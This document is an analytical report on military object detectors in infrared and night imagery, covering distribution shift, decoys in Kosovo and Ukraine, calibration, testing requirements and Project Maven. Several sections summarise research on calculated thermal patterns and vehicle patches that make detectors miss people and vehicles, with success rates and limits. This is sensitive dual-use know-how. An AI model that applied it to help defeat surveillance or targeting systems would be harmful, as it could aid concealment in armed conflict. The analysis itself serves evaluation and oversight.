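Converting the colour images to grey, which needs no AI, gave most of the benefit on Kust4K. Translation added only 0.8 points on Kust4K and 4.7 on VTUAV. Much of the detector's difficulty must therefore have come from unfamiliar roads, viewing angles and vehicle sizes, which a grey photograph shows as well as a thermal one. Using grey and translated images together recovered 69% of the possible gain on Kust4K and 55% on VTUAV.

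The rest is harder to recover because a colour image does not contain it. A parked car with a cold engine can look exactly like one that has just arrived, but the two look different in infrared. The generator has to estimate that difference from the infrared images it was trained on. Eker and colleagues got slightly better results from VTUAV by generating images in the style of each of the three training datasets in turn. These images scored 40.6% on their own and 41.6% with grey images added.

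Artificial images can also make recognition worse. A version of FLUX.2, an image-editing model, sometimes moved vehicles while changing their appearance, so the old labels marked empty road. Adding its images lowered the score by 4.5 points on both datasets. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues warn that simulated radar images often differ too much from measured ones to be used directly.

Changes to the detector cost less than new data but may recover less of the lost performance. Safdar and colleagues added a component for detecting very small objects, changed how the network combines fine and coarse detail, and varied the training images more. Together these changes raised the score at 3 km by 11.4 points, but it remained below 40%. The researchers measured this gain on a single dataset and did not report how much each change contributed at 3 km.

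More varied training data also helps, but its effect is hard to isolate. Models trained on IRSTD1k averaged 0.62 on SIRST, compared with 0.54 for those trained on NUDT. IRSTD1k has more varied backgrounds than SIRST, but it also includes many of the same kinds of sky scene, so part of its advantage may come from that similarity.

None of these studies measured the gain from combining sensors. In the WiSARD rescue images, thermal and visible-light detectors each found people the other missed, which is a reason to expect a gain. But a few scenes are not enough to estimate an error rate, and the visible-light camera may add little on an unlit night. A combined detector also needs training images from both cameras, so a distribution shift in either camera's images can affect it.

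Retraining also depends on someone noticing that the detector has started to fail, and its own confidence scores may not show this. Project Maven's software also did worse in unfamiliar terrain, and a force that enters a new area has few labelled infrared images of it on the first night. If the force has flown there by day, greyscale copies of the daytime pictures are an easy way to start retraining. Real infrared images can replace them as analysts label those from the first flights.

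## Camouflage, heat decoys and altered signatures

Unlike fog or unfamiliar terrain, an enemy can cause recognition errors on purpose and keep trying until something works. A detector that misses 10% of vehicles across a varied set of scenes may miss nearly all of them once the enemy learns which conditions cause the misses and recreates those conditions around every vehicle. Tests in bad weather are therefore a poor guide to performance against an opponent who adapts.

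The head of a Ukrainian firm that builds dummy weapons says in The Irish Times' *Ukraine decoy weapons exert fake military might and trigger Russian arms wastage* (2023) that the firm judges its dummies by whether Russian forces destroy them. If a dummy stands untouched for too long, the firm changes the design. One change made model howitzers appear hot in Russian thermal sights, as if they had been firing.

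Armies traditionally divide such measures into concealment, camouflage and decoys (Finabel, 2025). For infrared recognition, dividing them by the error they cause is more useful. Hiding a vehicle's heat makes observers and software miss it or mistake its type. A heated dummy makes them report a target that is not there. A newer measure, known mainly from research, rearranges the warm and cool areas on a person or vehicle so that software fails to detect it, although a human viewer can still see it.

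### Hiding heat

Most ground vehicles were not designed for stealth, so they stand out to cameras, radar and thermal imagers. Multispectral camouflage, which works against several kinds of sensor at once, has been available for more than two decades and reduces their signatures "to some extent," according to JED's *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2022).

In the Mourmelon trial, Valeton and Bijl compared three vehicles with and without thermal camouflage and found that its effect varied. For two of them, it made no overall difference to how well observers recognised the vehicle. Observers could usually recognise the third at up to 3,500 m without camouflage, but only up to about 2,000 m with it. They often mistook this vehicle for one particular vehicle of another type. Valeton and Bijl identify the vehicles only by letters because the results were confidential, so readers cannot tell whether observers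 were confusing a friendly vehicle with an enemy one.

The effect on the third vehicle appeared in all four available recordings. However, the observers had not trained on camouflaged vehicles, and practice might have restored some of the lost range. The camouflage on the other two vehicles may have made them harder to find, which is a large part of its purpose, but the experiment did not test this.

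### Decoys in Kosovo

During NATO's 78-day air campaign over Kosovo in 1999, Yugoslav troops set out dummy tanks and guns. Some imitated the infrared signature of a real vehicle, according to a 2001 RAND report that Business Insider quotes. NATO later investigated 181 reported strikes on tanks and self-propelled guns. Castle (1999), in *Doubts still linger over Nato's war evidence*, gives the results:

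| Investigators' finding | Reported strikes |
|---|---|
| Vehicle destroyed and found at the site | 26 |
| Hit supported by other sources | 67 |
| Duplicate report of a hit | 19 |
| Decoy | 9 |
| Impossible to confirm | 60 |

Without the duplicates, 162 strikes remain, and at least 6% of them hit decoys. If all 60 unconfirmed strikes had also hit decoys, the share would be 43%. The true share was probably much lower, since some weapons must have missed and the Yugoslav army had time to remove damaged vehicles. Some of the 67 supported hits may also have been on decoys, because a single extra source, such as cockpit video, was enough to support a pilot's report. A decoy that fooled the pilot might look just as real on video.

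According to *True Blue* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2000), the investigators counted 25 decoys among 1,102 validated strikes across all types of mobile target, or about 2%. Rebecca Grant, who wrote the article, had consulted for the US Air Force on the analysis of the campaign and defends the count as rigorous.

A Yugoslav general claimed that his army had lost only 13 tanks. NDU Press (2019) reports that many people still believe the true number was close to that, and that the campaign left an image of pilots fooled by decoys. But low tank losses would not show that decoys were the reason, because Yugoslav units also dug in, hid tanks between buildings and moved under cloud.

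These figures cannot show how often a decoy deceived a pilot who saw it, because that would also require knowing how many decoys pilots looked at and rejected. A Yugoslav official quoted in The Independent's *How fake guns and painting the roads fooled Nato* claimed that NATO took at least 12 hours to locate a missile launcher and return to bomb it, by which time troops had put a mock-up in its place. Nobody appears to have verified this. If it is true, faster image analysis would have helped NATO even without better recognition.

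### Decoys in Ukraine

Most of the numbers on decoys in Ukraine come from people with an interest in them. Army Recognition's *Ukrainian army reactivates World War 2 trick to deceive Russian drones* repeats Ukrainian accounts in The Washington Post that wooden dummies drew at least ten Kalibr cruise missiles in their first few weeks of use. Ukrinform's *Russia destroyed hundreds of Ukrainian decoy weapons*, which summarises a CNN report, relies on the steel company Metinvest for the claim that Russia has destroyed hundreds of the company's dummies. A Wall Street Journal article republished by Metinvest adds that a dummy gun now needs to show the heat of use as well as a convincing shape.

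Russian officials had claimed the destruction of at least five Patriot air-defence systems by May 2025, and they claimed as many as five more later that year. Yet Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October and was still operating Patriots. *False Targets, Real Survivability*, written for the Modern War Institute by two US air-defence officers who deployed in support of the US military's assistance group for Ukraine, attributes this discrepancy to decoys. The numbers do suggest that some Russian claims were false, but officials can exaggerate without being deceived, and they may have counted a single launcher or radar as a whole system.

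The officers' explanation of why decoys work is more persuasive than the count. Electronic interference and the risk of losing expensive drones have led both sides to use cheap ones with low-resolution video. A dummy needs to match only the details such a camera can resolve, which may be very few at long range. Soldiers stay near the dummy and move its parts so that it appears to be in use. Analysts may spot the mistake when they review the strike video, but by then the real unit has had time to fire or move.

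These accounts mostly describe human analysts looking at drone video. They do not report how often recognition software mistook a dummy for a weapon, or whether it did better than the analysts.

### Patterns that deceive infrared detectors

An adversarial example is an image or object designed to make a neural network fail. Its designers calculate how small changes to a pattern would affect a detector's confidence score, then repeatedly adjust the pattern to lower the score. The process resembles training, except that the pattern changes while the network's weights stay fixed. For a thermal detector, the finished pattern must consist of areas that appear warmer or cooler.

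In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested clothing that carries such a pattern but looks ordinary to the eye. For the detector, they trained YOLOv9 further on thermal street scenes, and it reached an average precision of 0.95 on new images. In the main physical test, volunteers turned around in front of a thermal camera at distances of 3, 5 and 7 m. The table shows the share of images in which the detector missed the person.

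| Clothing | Simulated images | Real images, indoors | Real images, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5% | 7% | 8% |
| Random thermal pattern | 38% | 27% | 23% |
| Calculated thermal pattern | 86% | 80% | 77% |

Any pattern disturbed the detector somewhat, but in real images the calculated pattern caused about three times as many misses as the random one. Hiding more heat does not necessarily work better. In an earlier study by the same group, fully insulated clothing had only a weak effect on a detector, perhaps because a cool figure still has a person's outline.

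The success rate is the share of images in which the detector misses a person, so at a rate of 80% the detector still finds the person in one image in five. If the misses were independent, it would find the person at least once in ten frames 89% of the time. Successive frames resemble one another, so the real chance would be lower, but a system that watches for several seconds may still raise an alarm.

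Distance is a greater limit for military use. The clothing worked in more than 78% of images at 3 to 8 m, but its effect fell quickly beyond that range because the pattern became too small and blurred. When standing volunteers crossed their arms, the success rate fell from 81% to 61%. The pattern also faded in weather above about 30°C, when its cool areas approached body temperature. It still worked in 75% of images in fog, but those tests were also at close range.

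In two other experiments, the deception weakened at different distances. In *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026), cold patches on a person's clothing deceived the older YOLOv3 detector in 93% of images at 4.8 to 8.4 m, but the effect weakened towards the far end of that range. In *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026), a person walked towards the camera from 45 m to 15 m. The pattern being tested worked well at distances over 25 m but less well closer up, where the detector could pick out more of the person's features. A pattern may therefore deceive an approaching drone at some distances and fail at others.

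Someone hiding from an enemy drone is unlikely to have a copy of its detector, so a pattern has to work against detectors it wasn't designed for. The pattern that Zhu and colleagues calculated for YOLOv9 alone deceived nine other detectors in only 26% to 58% of simulated images. A second pattern, calculated for three detectors at once, raised this to 70% to 81%. The second pattern did worse in real images, deceiving a detector called DINO in 57% of them and YOLOv8 in 68%. The nine test detectors are closely related to the three used to make the second pattern, so a military detector with a different design and secret training data might be harder to deceive.

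The best defence that Zhu and colleagues tested, adding adversarial images to the detector's training data, reduced the pattern's success rate in simulation only from 86% to 75%. Adding a larger share of such images lowered the detector's average precision on ordinary images by more than 10%. An armed force that trained its detector to resist such patterns could therefore miss more of the people who are not trying to deceive it.

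These are all research tests. No public account of recent fighting appears to show that a calculated thermal pattern has protected anyone from a military detector.

### What a second sensor adds

An enemy who fools a thermal camera may still be obvious to an ordinary one. *CDUPatch* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this using drone images of vehicles with patterns placed on their roofs. The first two columns show the paper's results for the YOLOv5 detector on digital images, restated as the share of detections that remained. The last column is a calculation of what a system could achieve if it reported a vehicle whenever either camera detected one.

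| Pattern | Visible | Infrared | Either, if misses are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not adapted to infrared | 59% | 79% | 91% |
| Adapted to both | 31% | 26% | 49% |

A second sensor protects well against a measure designed to fool only the first, but much less well against one designed to fool both. The second sensor's advantage is probably smaller than the last column suggests, because an angle that helps the pattern work in one image may also help it in the other. A system that accepts a report from either camera also accepts the false alarms of both.

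Across four detectors and four image collections, the adapted pattern suppressed 58% to 75% of detections, compared with 2% to 19% for random patches. Patterns made for one detector suppressed 45% to 57% when Long and colleagues tried them on another. They report that the patterns worked in physical tests at roughly 10 to 100 m, but only when the vehicle was within a limited range of angles to the camera.

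The experiment has little bearing on use at night, because the infrared part of the pattern appears when sunlight heats the surface unevenly. In the paper's formula, the temperature differences disappear without sunlight. Long and colleagues argue that the effect is consistent because sunlight is always present in sunny or cloudy weather, but this is true only by day. *AdvDyn* (2026) notes that fixed thermal patterns in general blur at the edges and drift in temperature outside the laboratory. It proposes surfaces that change their infrared emission electrically, which could adapt to the surroundings.

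Combining sensors can also create a weakness. Software that merges visible and infrared images normally assumes that an object appears in the same place in both. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) describes an attack that shifts the infrared evidence so that the two images no longer match.

None of these experiments included radar, which would complement a thermal imager at night better than an ordinary camera would. A pattern of warm and cool areas may not change a radar echo, so radar might well detect a vehicle that the thermal detector missed. Zhou and colleagues list resistance to adversarial changes and electronic jamming among the requirements for radar recognition, so radar has weaknesses too. Receivers that pick up radio signals can also help, since a dummy air-defence radar does not transmit. Ukraine's Patriot crews reduce this advantage by strictly limiting their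 transmissions, which makes a silent dummy more believable.

### Whether people are deceived too

Thermal camouflage and heat decoys have deceived people as well as they could be expected to deceive machines, but calculated patterns work mainly on software. Zhu and colleagues hand-labelled the people in all 6,000 images from their main physical test, including anyone the detector missed. The labellers knew that a volunteer was there, so this does not show that a tired operator would notice. *Thermal Topology Collapse* had twenty volunteers rate how inconspicuous four kinds of pattern looked. Its own pattern scored 3.6 out of 5 and the others between 2.6 and 3.2, but the study did not test whether the volunteers would overlook the wearer.

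A person who checks only the software's reports will overlook anyone these patterns hide, as with any other target the software misses.

Decoys cause the opposite problem, because they can fool both the software and the person checking its reports. In the earlier invented example, a detector and a human checker produced 180 reports, of which 81, or 45%, were correct. Suppose the enemy adds 100 dummies that both treat like real targets. The detector reports 90 of them and the person accepts 81. The total rises to 261 reports, of which only 31% are correct. Strikes on the dummies waste ammunition, and may kill residents if the dummies stand beside a village.

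## Overconfidence, and how much testing an error rate needs

A detector's confidence often stays high when decoys, fog or unfamiliar terrain make it less accurate, so an operator can't safely use confidence to decide which reports to act on. An armed force therefore has to test the detector in each condition to learn how accurate it is there. A few trials can expose a bad failure, but it takes hundreds to show that errors are rare.

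### Where the confidence score comes from

The last layer of a recognition network produces one number for each class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

score of class k = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j)

If the logits for one object are 5 for "tank", 2 for "truck" and 1 for "car", softmax gives "tank" a score of 0.94. Many detectors use a similar function that scores each class separately. Neither function's output depends on how often the network has been right. A combine harvester that produced the same logits would also be labelled "tank" with a score of 0.94.

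Training tends to push the scores up. The usual training penalty is minus the logarithm of the score for the correct class, so raising that score from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the penalty from 0.105 to 0.010, even though the label was already right. Training can therefore keep increasing the network's confidence after the network labels nearly every training image correctly.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that, during one stretch of training, a 110-layer network's error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities became less accurate. They also compared a network of that depth with an older five-layer design. The deep network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the older network's average confidence roughly matched its accuracy.

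Detectors also process their scores, for example by discarding weak or overlapping boxes. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) found that in Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, such steps turned scores that were too low into scores that were too high. *Beyond Classification* (2023) concluded that modern detectors are "intrinsically miscalibrated", even on data similar to their training data.

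### Expected calibration error

A detector is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the reports with a score of 0.9 are correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the detections into bins by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and weight it by the bin's share of all detections:

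ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of detections in bin b, and N is the total. An invented example with 1,000 detections shows how it works:

| Average confidence | Detections | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 200 | 70% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 | 300 | 50% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 500 | 20% | 0 | 0 |

The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20 for the most confident reports, which an operator is most likely to act on. The ECE, which averages this gap over all detections, is only 0.07. Half the detections are weak ones that the operator would probably never see, and they bring the average down.

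ECE also leaves out missed targets, because they have no score. A detector could achieve an ECE of zero by giving every report the same score, equal to its overall accuracy, but those scores would not help distinguish correct reports from false ones.

The result also depends on what counts as correct. Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, studied people in thermal images taken from drones at 60 to 130 m. The smallest people fill a box of about 4 by 12 pixels. If the detector's box is off by 2 pixels sideways and 1 pixel vertically, the overlap (IoU) is 0.30 and the detection counts as wrong. Under a measure based on distance instead of overlap, 84% of the failed detections with no other person nearby counted as correct.

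Adding a penalty for miscalibration during training is a common remedy for overconfidence, but it increased the calibration error when Zhang and Su based the penalty on the overlap between predicted and labelled locations. In the most cluttered scenes, the error rose from 0.069 to 0.076. Some of a detector's apparent overconfidence about small objects may come from the scoring rule, because an error of 2 pixels can greatly reduce the overlap for a small object but would hardly matter to a rescue team.

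### The Air Force test of 2021

*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Defense One, 2021) reports the best-known military example of overconfidence, described by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official. An experimental target-recognition program first received data from a sensor that searched for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant, then from another that searched for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" while its confidence was 90%. If both figures are averages over the same reports, the expected calibration error (ECE) was at least 0.65.

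The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed. Simpson attributed the failure to training on the wrong data and did not mention darkness or weather. The test is therefore an example of distribution shift and does not show how well machines see at night.

The only source for this account is one official's remarks, and the Air Force appears to have published no data from the test. Outsiders cannot tell how many images the testers used, which of the three changes worsened performance, or whether "25 percent" refers to the share of missiles found or the share of reports that were correct.

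Later reports have added errors. A 2026 article in Air Force Times says the program scored 25% "in real conditions", which a reader could easily take to mean combat or bad weather. The original report describes only a change of data. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* calls the surface-to-surface missile a surface-to-air one. It also calls the network's 90% score a "confidence interval", which is a statistical range around an estimate.

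### Calibration at night, in bad weather and in infrared

Published research supports Simpson's general point. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested image classifiers on photographs with 16 kinds of distortion, each at five strengths. As the distortion increased, accuracy and the quality of the confidence estimates got worse, whichever method produced the estimates. A method that was well calibrated on ordinary test images could still be poorly calibrated on distorted ones.

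Newer studies of detectors on real night images have more mixed results. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on clear daytime road scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The table shows three of the detectors, including DETR, which uses a transformer, a newer type of network.

| Detector | mAP, clear day | mAP, night | ECE, clear day | ECE, night |
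|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 68% | 32% | 0.021 | 0.014 |
| Faster R-CNN | 56% | 28% | 0.202 | 0.256 |
| DETR | 28% | 10% | 0.438 | 0.579 |

DETR's calibration got even worse at night, but it had done poorly by day too, so its result may reflect weak training more than darkness. YOLO11m lost more than half its accuracy while its ECE improved slightly. This can happen because a detector can miss most of the vehicles and still give suitable scores to the few it reports. A very low ECE may also come from large numbers of near-zero scores, as in the invented example. An army that monitored only calibration would not notice YOLO11m's loss of accuracy.

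Mahin and colleagues attribute the changes entirely to weather and light. But the clear daytime images came from the BDD100K collection and all the others from ACDC, so the roads and cameras differed too.

A detector's uncertainty estimates can be less reliable in infrared than in visible light. *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (2026) tested whether a detector of small drones reported more uncertainty when it located the drone badly. It measured this with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The detector scored 0.748 on visible-light images but only 0.560 on infrared ones, although it located drones about as well in both. Drone size did not explain the difference, and the cause is unknown.

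Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes*, gave a person detector the measured temperature difference between each person and the background. The detector's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.142, compared with about 0.05 when they shuffled these values among people or removed the absolute scale. Yet the measured values improved detection by 2.2 points of mean average precision (mAP) over similar values computed from an ordinary greyscale image. Better thermal data can therefore improve detection without improving calibration.

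### Methods for correcting confidence

*Temperature scaling* is the simplest correction. Developers divide every logit by a number T, the "temperature" (unrelated to heat), before applying softmax. With T = 2, the score for "tank" in the example above drops from 0.94 to 0.74. Developers choose the value of T that best fits a set of labelled images kept out of training. Scaling doesn't change the order of the classes, so the label and the accuracy stay the same, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) points out.

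The method assumes that the images in use resemble those used to set T. A value chosen by day stays the same at night, when the detector may need a much larger one. In the infrared study by Zhang and colleagues, temperature scaling removed most of the increase in calibration error caused by keeping the absolute temperature scale, but not the increase caused by matching each person with the right background. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors under changing conditions, notes that recalibrating is hard without labelled images from the new setting. It adds that a change in conditions can make a detector underconfident as well as overconfident, so lowering all the scores as a precaution may not help.

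An *ensemble* is a group of networks trained separately on the same task, whose scores developers average. If the networks disagree about an unfamiliar image, the average falls. Ovadia and colleagues compared the two methods on distorted versions of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes:

| Method | ECE, median distortion | ECE, 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| One network, uncorrected | 0.127 | 0.288 |
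| One network with temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 |

An ensemble of five networks gave most of the benefit, but it needs about five times as much computing as a single network, which matters on a small drone. Ensembles also depend on the networks making different mistakes, and networks trained on the same images can share a mistake. If every MSTAR image of one tank type shows the same soil, ten networks may all learn to identify the tank by the soil and agree confidently on the wrong answer.

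*Detection of unfamiliar inputs* adds an alarm for images that differ too much from the training data. Developers might set it to flag 5% of familiar images. The method works only if the images that cause errors also look unusual to the network, and they don't always. When Ovadia and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits and then showed them letters, most methods still produced confident answers. A good decoy is even harder to detect because it is designed to look familiar. In a new region, the alarm may instead flag nearly every image, including those the detector would have labelled correctly.

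*Conformal prediction* offers a mathematical guarantee of how often software's answers will include the right one. In its simplest form, the software reports a list of labels, such as "tank or tractor", instead of one. Developers use a set of labelled calibration images to work out how long the lists must be for, say, 90% of them to include the right label. The guarantee requires the calibration images and the new images to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. Software calibrated on daytime images doesn't meet this condition at night. In *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025), the lists from one method contained the right label 80% of the time in light artificial fog, 67% in thicker fog and 41% in the thickest.

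The guarantee can fail even if the images look the same as before. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that a change in how common each class is can break it. A detector calibrated on a test range where half the objects are targets would face such a change over a town. Developers can calibrate for the worst setting they know of, but in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) this made the lists far more cautious than necessary. Such lists can include too many labels to be of much use to an operator, such as "tank, truck or tractor" for every vehicle.

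A related method, conformal risk control, limits the average share of objects that a detector misses. Developers choose the highest score threshold τ that satisfies

n/(n + 1) × R(τ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of calibration images, R(τ) is the average share of objects missed in them, and α is the limit. With 99 images and a limit of 20%, the detector may miss at most 19.2% of the objects in the calibration images. The small margin allows for having only 99 of them.

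Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, set detection thresholds on road images with the aim of missing no more than 20% of objects. A threshold set on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. A separate threshold for night brought misses back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. In fog, rain, snow and sand, separate thresholds produced only 1.6 to 6.2. Using separate thresholds also requires the software to identify the current condition, and the researchers could not reliably identify fog from the camera alone.

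Taylor and colleagues propose that users instead decide how many false alarms, λ, they would accept to avoid one miss. The software then keeps a detection if its probability p of being real is at least 1/(1 + λ). At 15 false alarms per miss, it keeps any detection with p above about 6%. This gives a commander a meaningful choice, but it needs an accurate p, and p tends to become inaccurate after a shift.

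### How many trials an error rate needs

Every correction and any direct measurement of the detector's error rate therefore need labelled examples from the conditions in which the detector will work. The number of examples needed depends mainly on how low the error rate must be.

If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. For p = 1% and n = 299, this is just under 5%, so a tester who sees no errors in 299 trials can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. But a force also needs to know under which conditions that holds, and five levels of light, five kinds of weather, four terrains and four types of target make 400 combinations.

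| Error rate to rule out | Error-free trials | Trials for 400 combinations tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 11,600 |
| 5% | 59 | 23,600 |
| 1% | 299 | 119,600 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,198,000 |

These figures are minimums because they allow no errors. With one error, the tester needs 473 trials to reach the same conclusion about a 1% rate, and with two errors, 628. A detector with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without an error.

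An error rate below 1% may still be too high. If targets were as rare as in the earlier invented example, a detector that raised false alarms on 1% of the other objects would be wrong in just over half its reports.

Gross failures take far fewer tests to find. If a program is right only 25% of the time, as in Simpson's account, the chance that it gets at least nine of ten independent trials right is about 1 in 34,000. Ten labelled images from the second sensor would almost certainly have revealed the problem, however confident the program was.

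The trials must also be independent, and video frames are not. Suppose a drone passes a vehicle ten times and records 30 frames on each pass. If errors within a pass have a correlation of 0.9, the 300 frames are equivalent to only about 11 independent trials (by a standard formula, 300 divided by 1 + 29 × 0.9). Even with no errors, the tester could rule out only error rates above about 24%.

Published benchmarks have the same weakness. The night images that Mahin and colleagues used contained 22 trucks. YOLO11m found 5 of them, or 23%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 8% to 45%, even if each truck is treated as an independent trial. The sample is large enough to show that the detector was poor at finding trucks at night, but too small to give a useful estimate of its detection rate.

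### When testers can pool conditions

No programme is likely to run 119,600 separate trials for one detector, especially if the trials need real enemy equipment in snow or fog. Testers can reduce the number by combining results from different conditions, but they need a reason to expect similar error rates across those conditions.

Synthetic aperture radar does not depend on daylight, so testers can reasonably combine day and night trials if the ground and weather are alike. Combining them would be a mistake for a thermal imager, because the sun changes which parts of a scene are warm. Success at a long distance also does not guarantee success at a shorter one, as the Mourmelon trial showed.

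A pooled average doesn't show how a detector performs in each combination, as separate tests would. Suppose a detector works perfectly in 399 combinations and always fails in the last. If all are equally common, its average error rate is 0.25%, well below 1%. It has a 47% chance of passing 299 randomly chosen trials without an error, because that is the chance that none of them falls in the bad combination. The average would be a fair guide only if the enemy did not seek out that combination.

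A statistical model can reduce the amount of testing needed. If light, weather, terrain and target each affect the error rate separately, a model of the 400 combinations needs only 15 numbers, and every trial helps to estimate several of them. But the model will miss problems that arise only when two conditions coincide, such as thermal crossover, in which the time of day and a bridge's material together make the bridge disappear from a thermal image.

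Testers could look for such problems first with ten trials in each combination, or 4,000 in all. This would expose most gross failures, and they could then run more trials on the combinations that looked doubtful or where errors would be most dangerous. The first round would not show that errors are rare in any one combination, since ten trials without an error are compatible with a true error rate as high as 26%.

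Simulated images can add trials cheaply, but only if the detector makes the same mistakes on them as on real images. Checking that requires real images. Developers often use simulated images because they have few pictures of foreign missiles, and that shortage also makes the check harder to do.

### What the United States requires

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, reissued in January 2023, requires developmental and operational testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The weapons must work as expected in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures. A tester who followed this closely would not rely on results averaged across conditions. But the directive sets no maximum error rate, number of trials or level of statistical confidence. A programme that tested 5 combinations of conditions and one that tested 400 could both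 claim to comply if officials accepted the tests as realistic.

Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, although the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for urgent military need. Reviewers therefore decide how much evidence is enough, and they need specialists who can recognize that 300 frames of the same vehicle are not 300 independent trials.

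The Pentagon has reduced the number of such specialists. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to judge independently whether major weapons work. The armed services run most of the tests, while the office approves the plans for major programmes and reports on the results. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office reduced to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous size, and ended its contractor support. He said an internal review had found redundant work and the change would save more than $300 million a year. The services can still run as many trials as before, but fewer people outside them can question how they chose the conditions or counted the errors.

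Records from actual strikes could fill some of the gaps if investigators established what each weapon had hit, but the Pentagon has lost staff in this area too. Air Force Times, citing Politico, reports that Hegseth cut the workforce of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90% in early 2026, and the team that assesses civilian casualties for US Central Command from ten people to one.

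Retraining on local images is the best remedy for unfamiliar terrain, but it adds to the testing, because the directive requires new tests when machine learning changes how a weapon operates. A force that retrained its detector after the first night in a new area could rerun it on stored images within hours to check that it had not become worse at its old tasks, but those images would not include the new area. If the force expected to meet 20 combinations of conditions there, ten trials in each would take 200 labelled examples and catch most gross failures. Showing an error rate below 1% in all 20 would take at least 5,980 examples, and the force would have to start again after the next retraining.

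## What is known from Project Maven and the war in Ukraine

Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that applies AI to drone and satellite images, had trained its recognition software mostly on images of deserts. When the software had to find Russian tanks in Ukrainian snow in early 2022, its scores fell sharply, and the US military had to retrain it during the war. The public record of Maven is good evidence that unfamiliar surroundings can make a detector much less reliable, but it contains almost no evidence about how detectors perform in darkness.

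Most of the figures in that record come from one journalist, Katrina Manson of Bloomberg News, who interviewed people who built and used Maven for her 2026 book on the project. They had little reason to invent the failures they described, so the interviews are good evidence of what went wrong, but they are weaker evidence of how often, because the percentages rarely come with the number of images, the types of objects or the number of false alarms.

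### What the software does

Maven is the name of both the recognition software and the wider programme. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, computer-vision models find potential targets in drone and satellite video and mark them with yellow boxes. Maven Smart System, a platform built mainly by Palantir, shows these detections on a digital map alongside other intelligence. A user can select a detected object, compare the weapons within range, order a strike and watch the result without leaving the platform.

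The map also outlines friendly forces, schools and hospitals in blue, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. A display like this might have helped headquarters notice that the building in Kunduz was a hospital.

Maven uses radar and infrared images as well as ordinary photographs, so it can work at night. No public accuracy figures are given separately for each sensor, or for day and night. Maven has also included large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude, since the Pentagon adopted them for classified work. These models help officers plan strikes and process approvals, but they do not find targets in the images, as Manson explains in Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*.

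The Pentagon wanted the software mainly because it had more images than its analysts could review. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's images from the company's satellites. Software that detects something in an image nobody would otherwise have opened can be useful even if it makes many mistakes.

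### The first trials

Manson says in NPR's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026) that the first models were trained on commercial pictures and could recognise the tiers of a wedding cake, a bridal veil or a groom's suit. Maven's developers adapted them for drone video and sent them abroad at the end of 2017. Early versions labelled trees as people, rocks as buildings and a cloud as a school bus.

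Reports of Maven's accuracy differ widely. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing Defense One, gives a figure of about 80% for identifying people, vehicles and types of building after a week of trials in the Middle East. Kraus reports that more than half of Maven's detections in Somalia were wrong, and that the special operators there disconnected it.

Both figures could be correct, because the places differed and "accuracy" may not have meant the share of reports that were right. A detector can correctly label four out of five people in its view and still produce mostly false alarms, because a drone passes over far more bushes and rocks than people.

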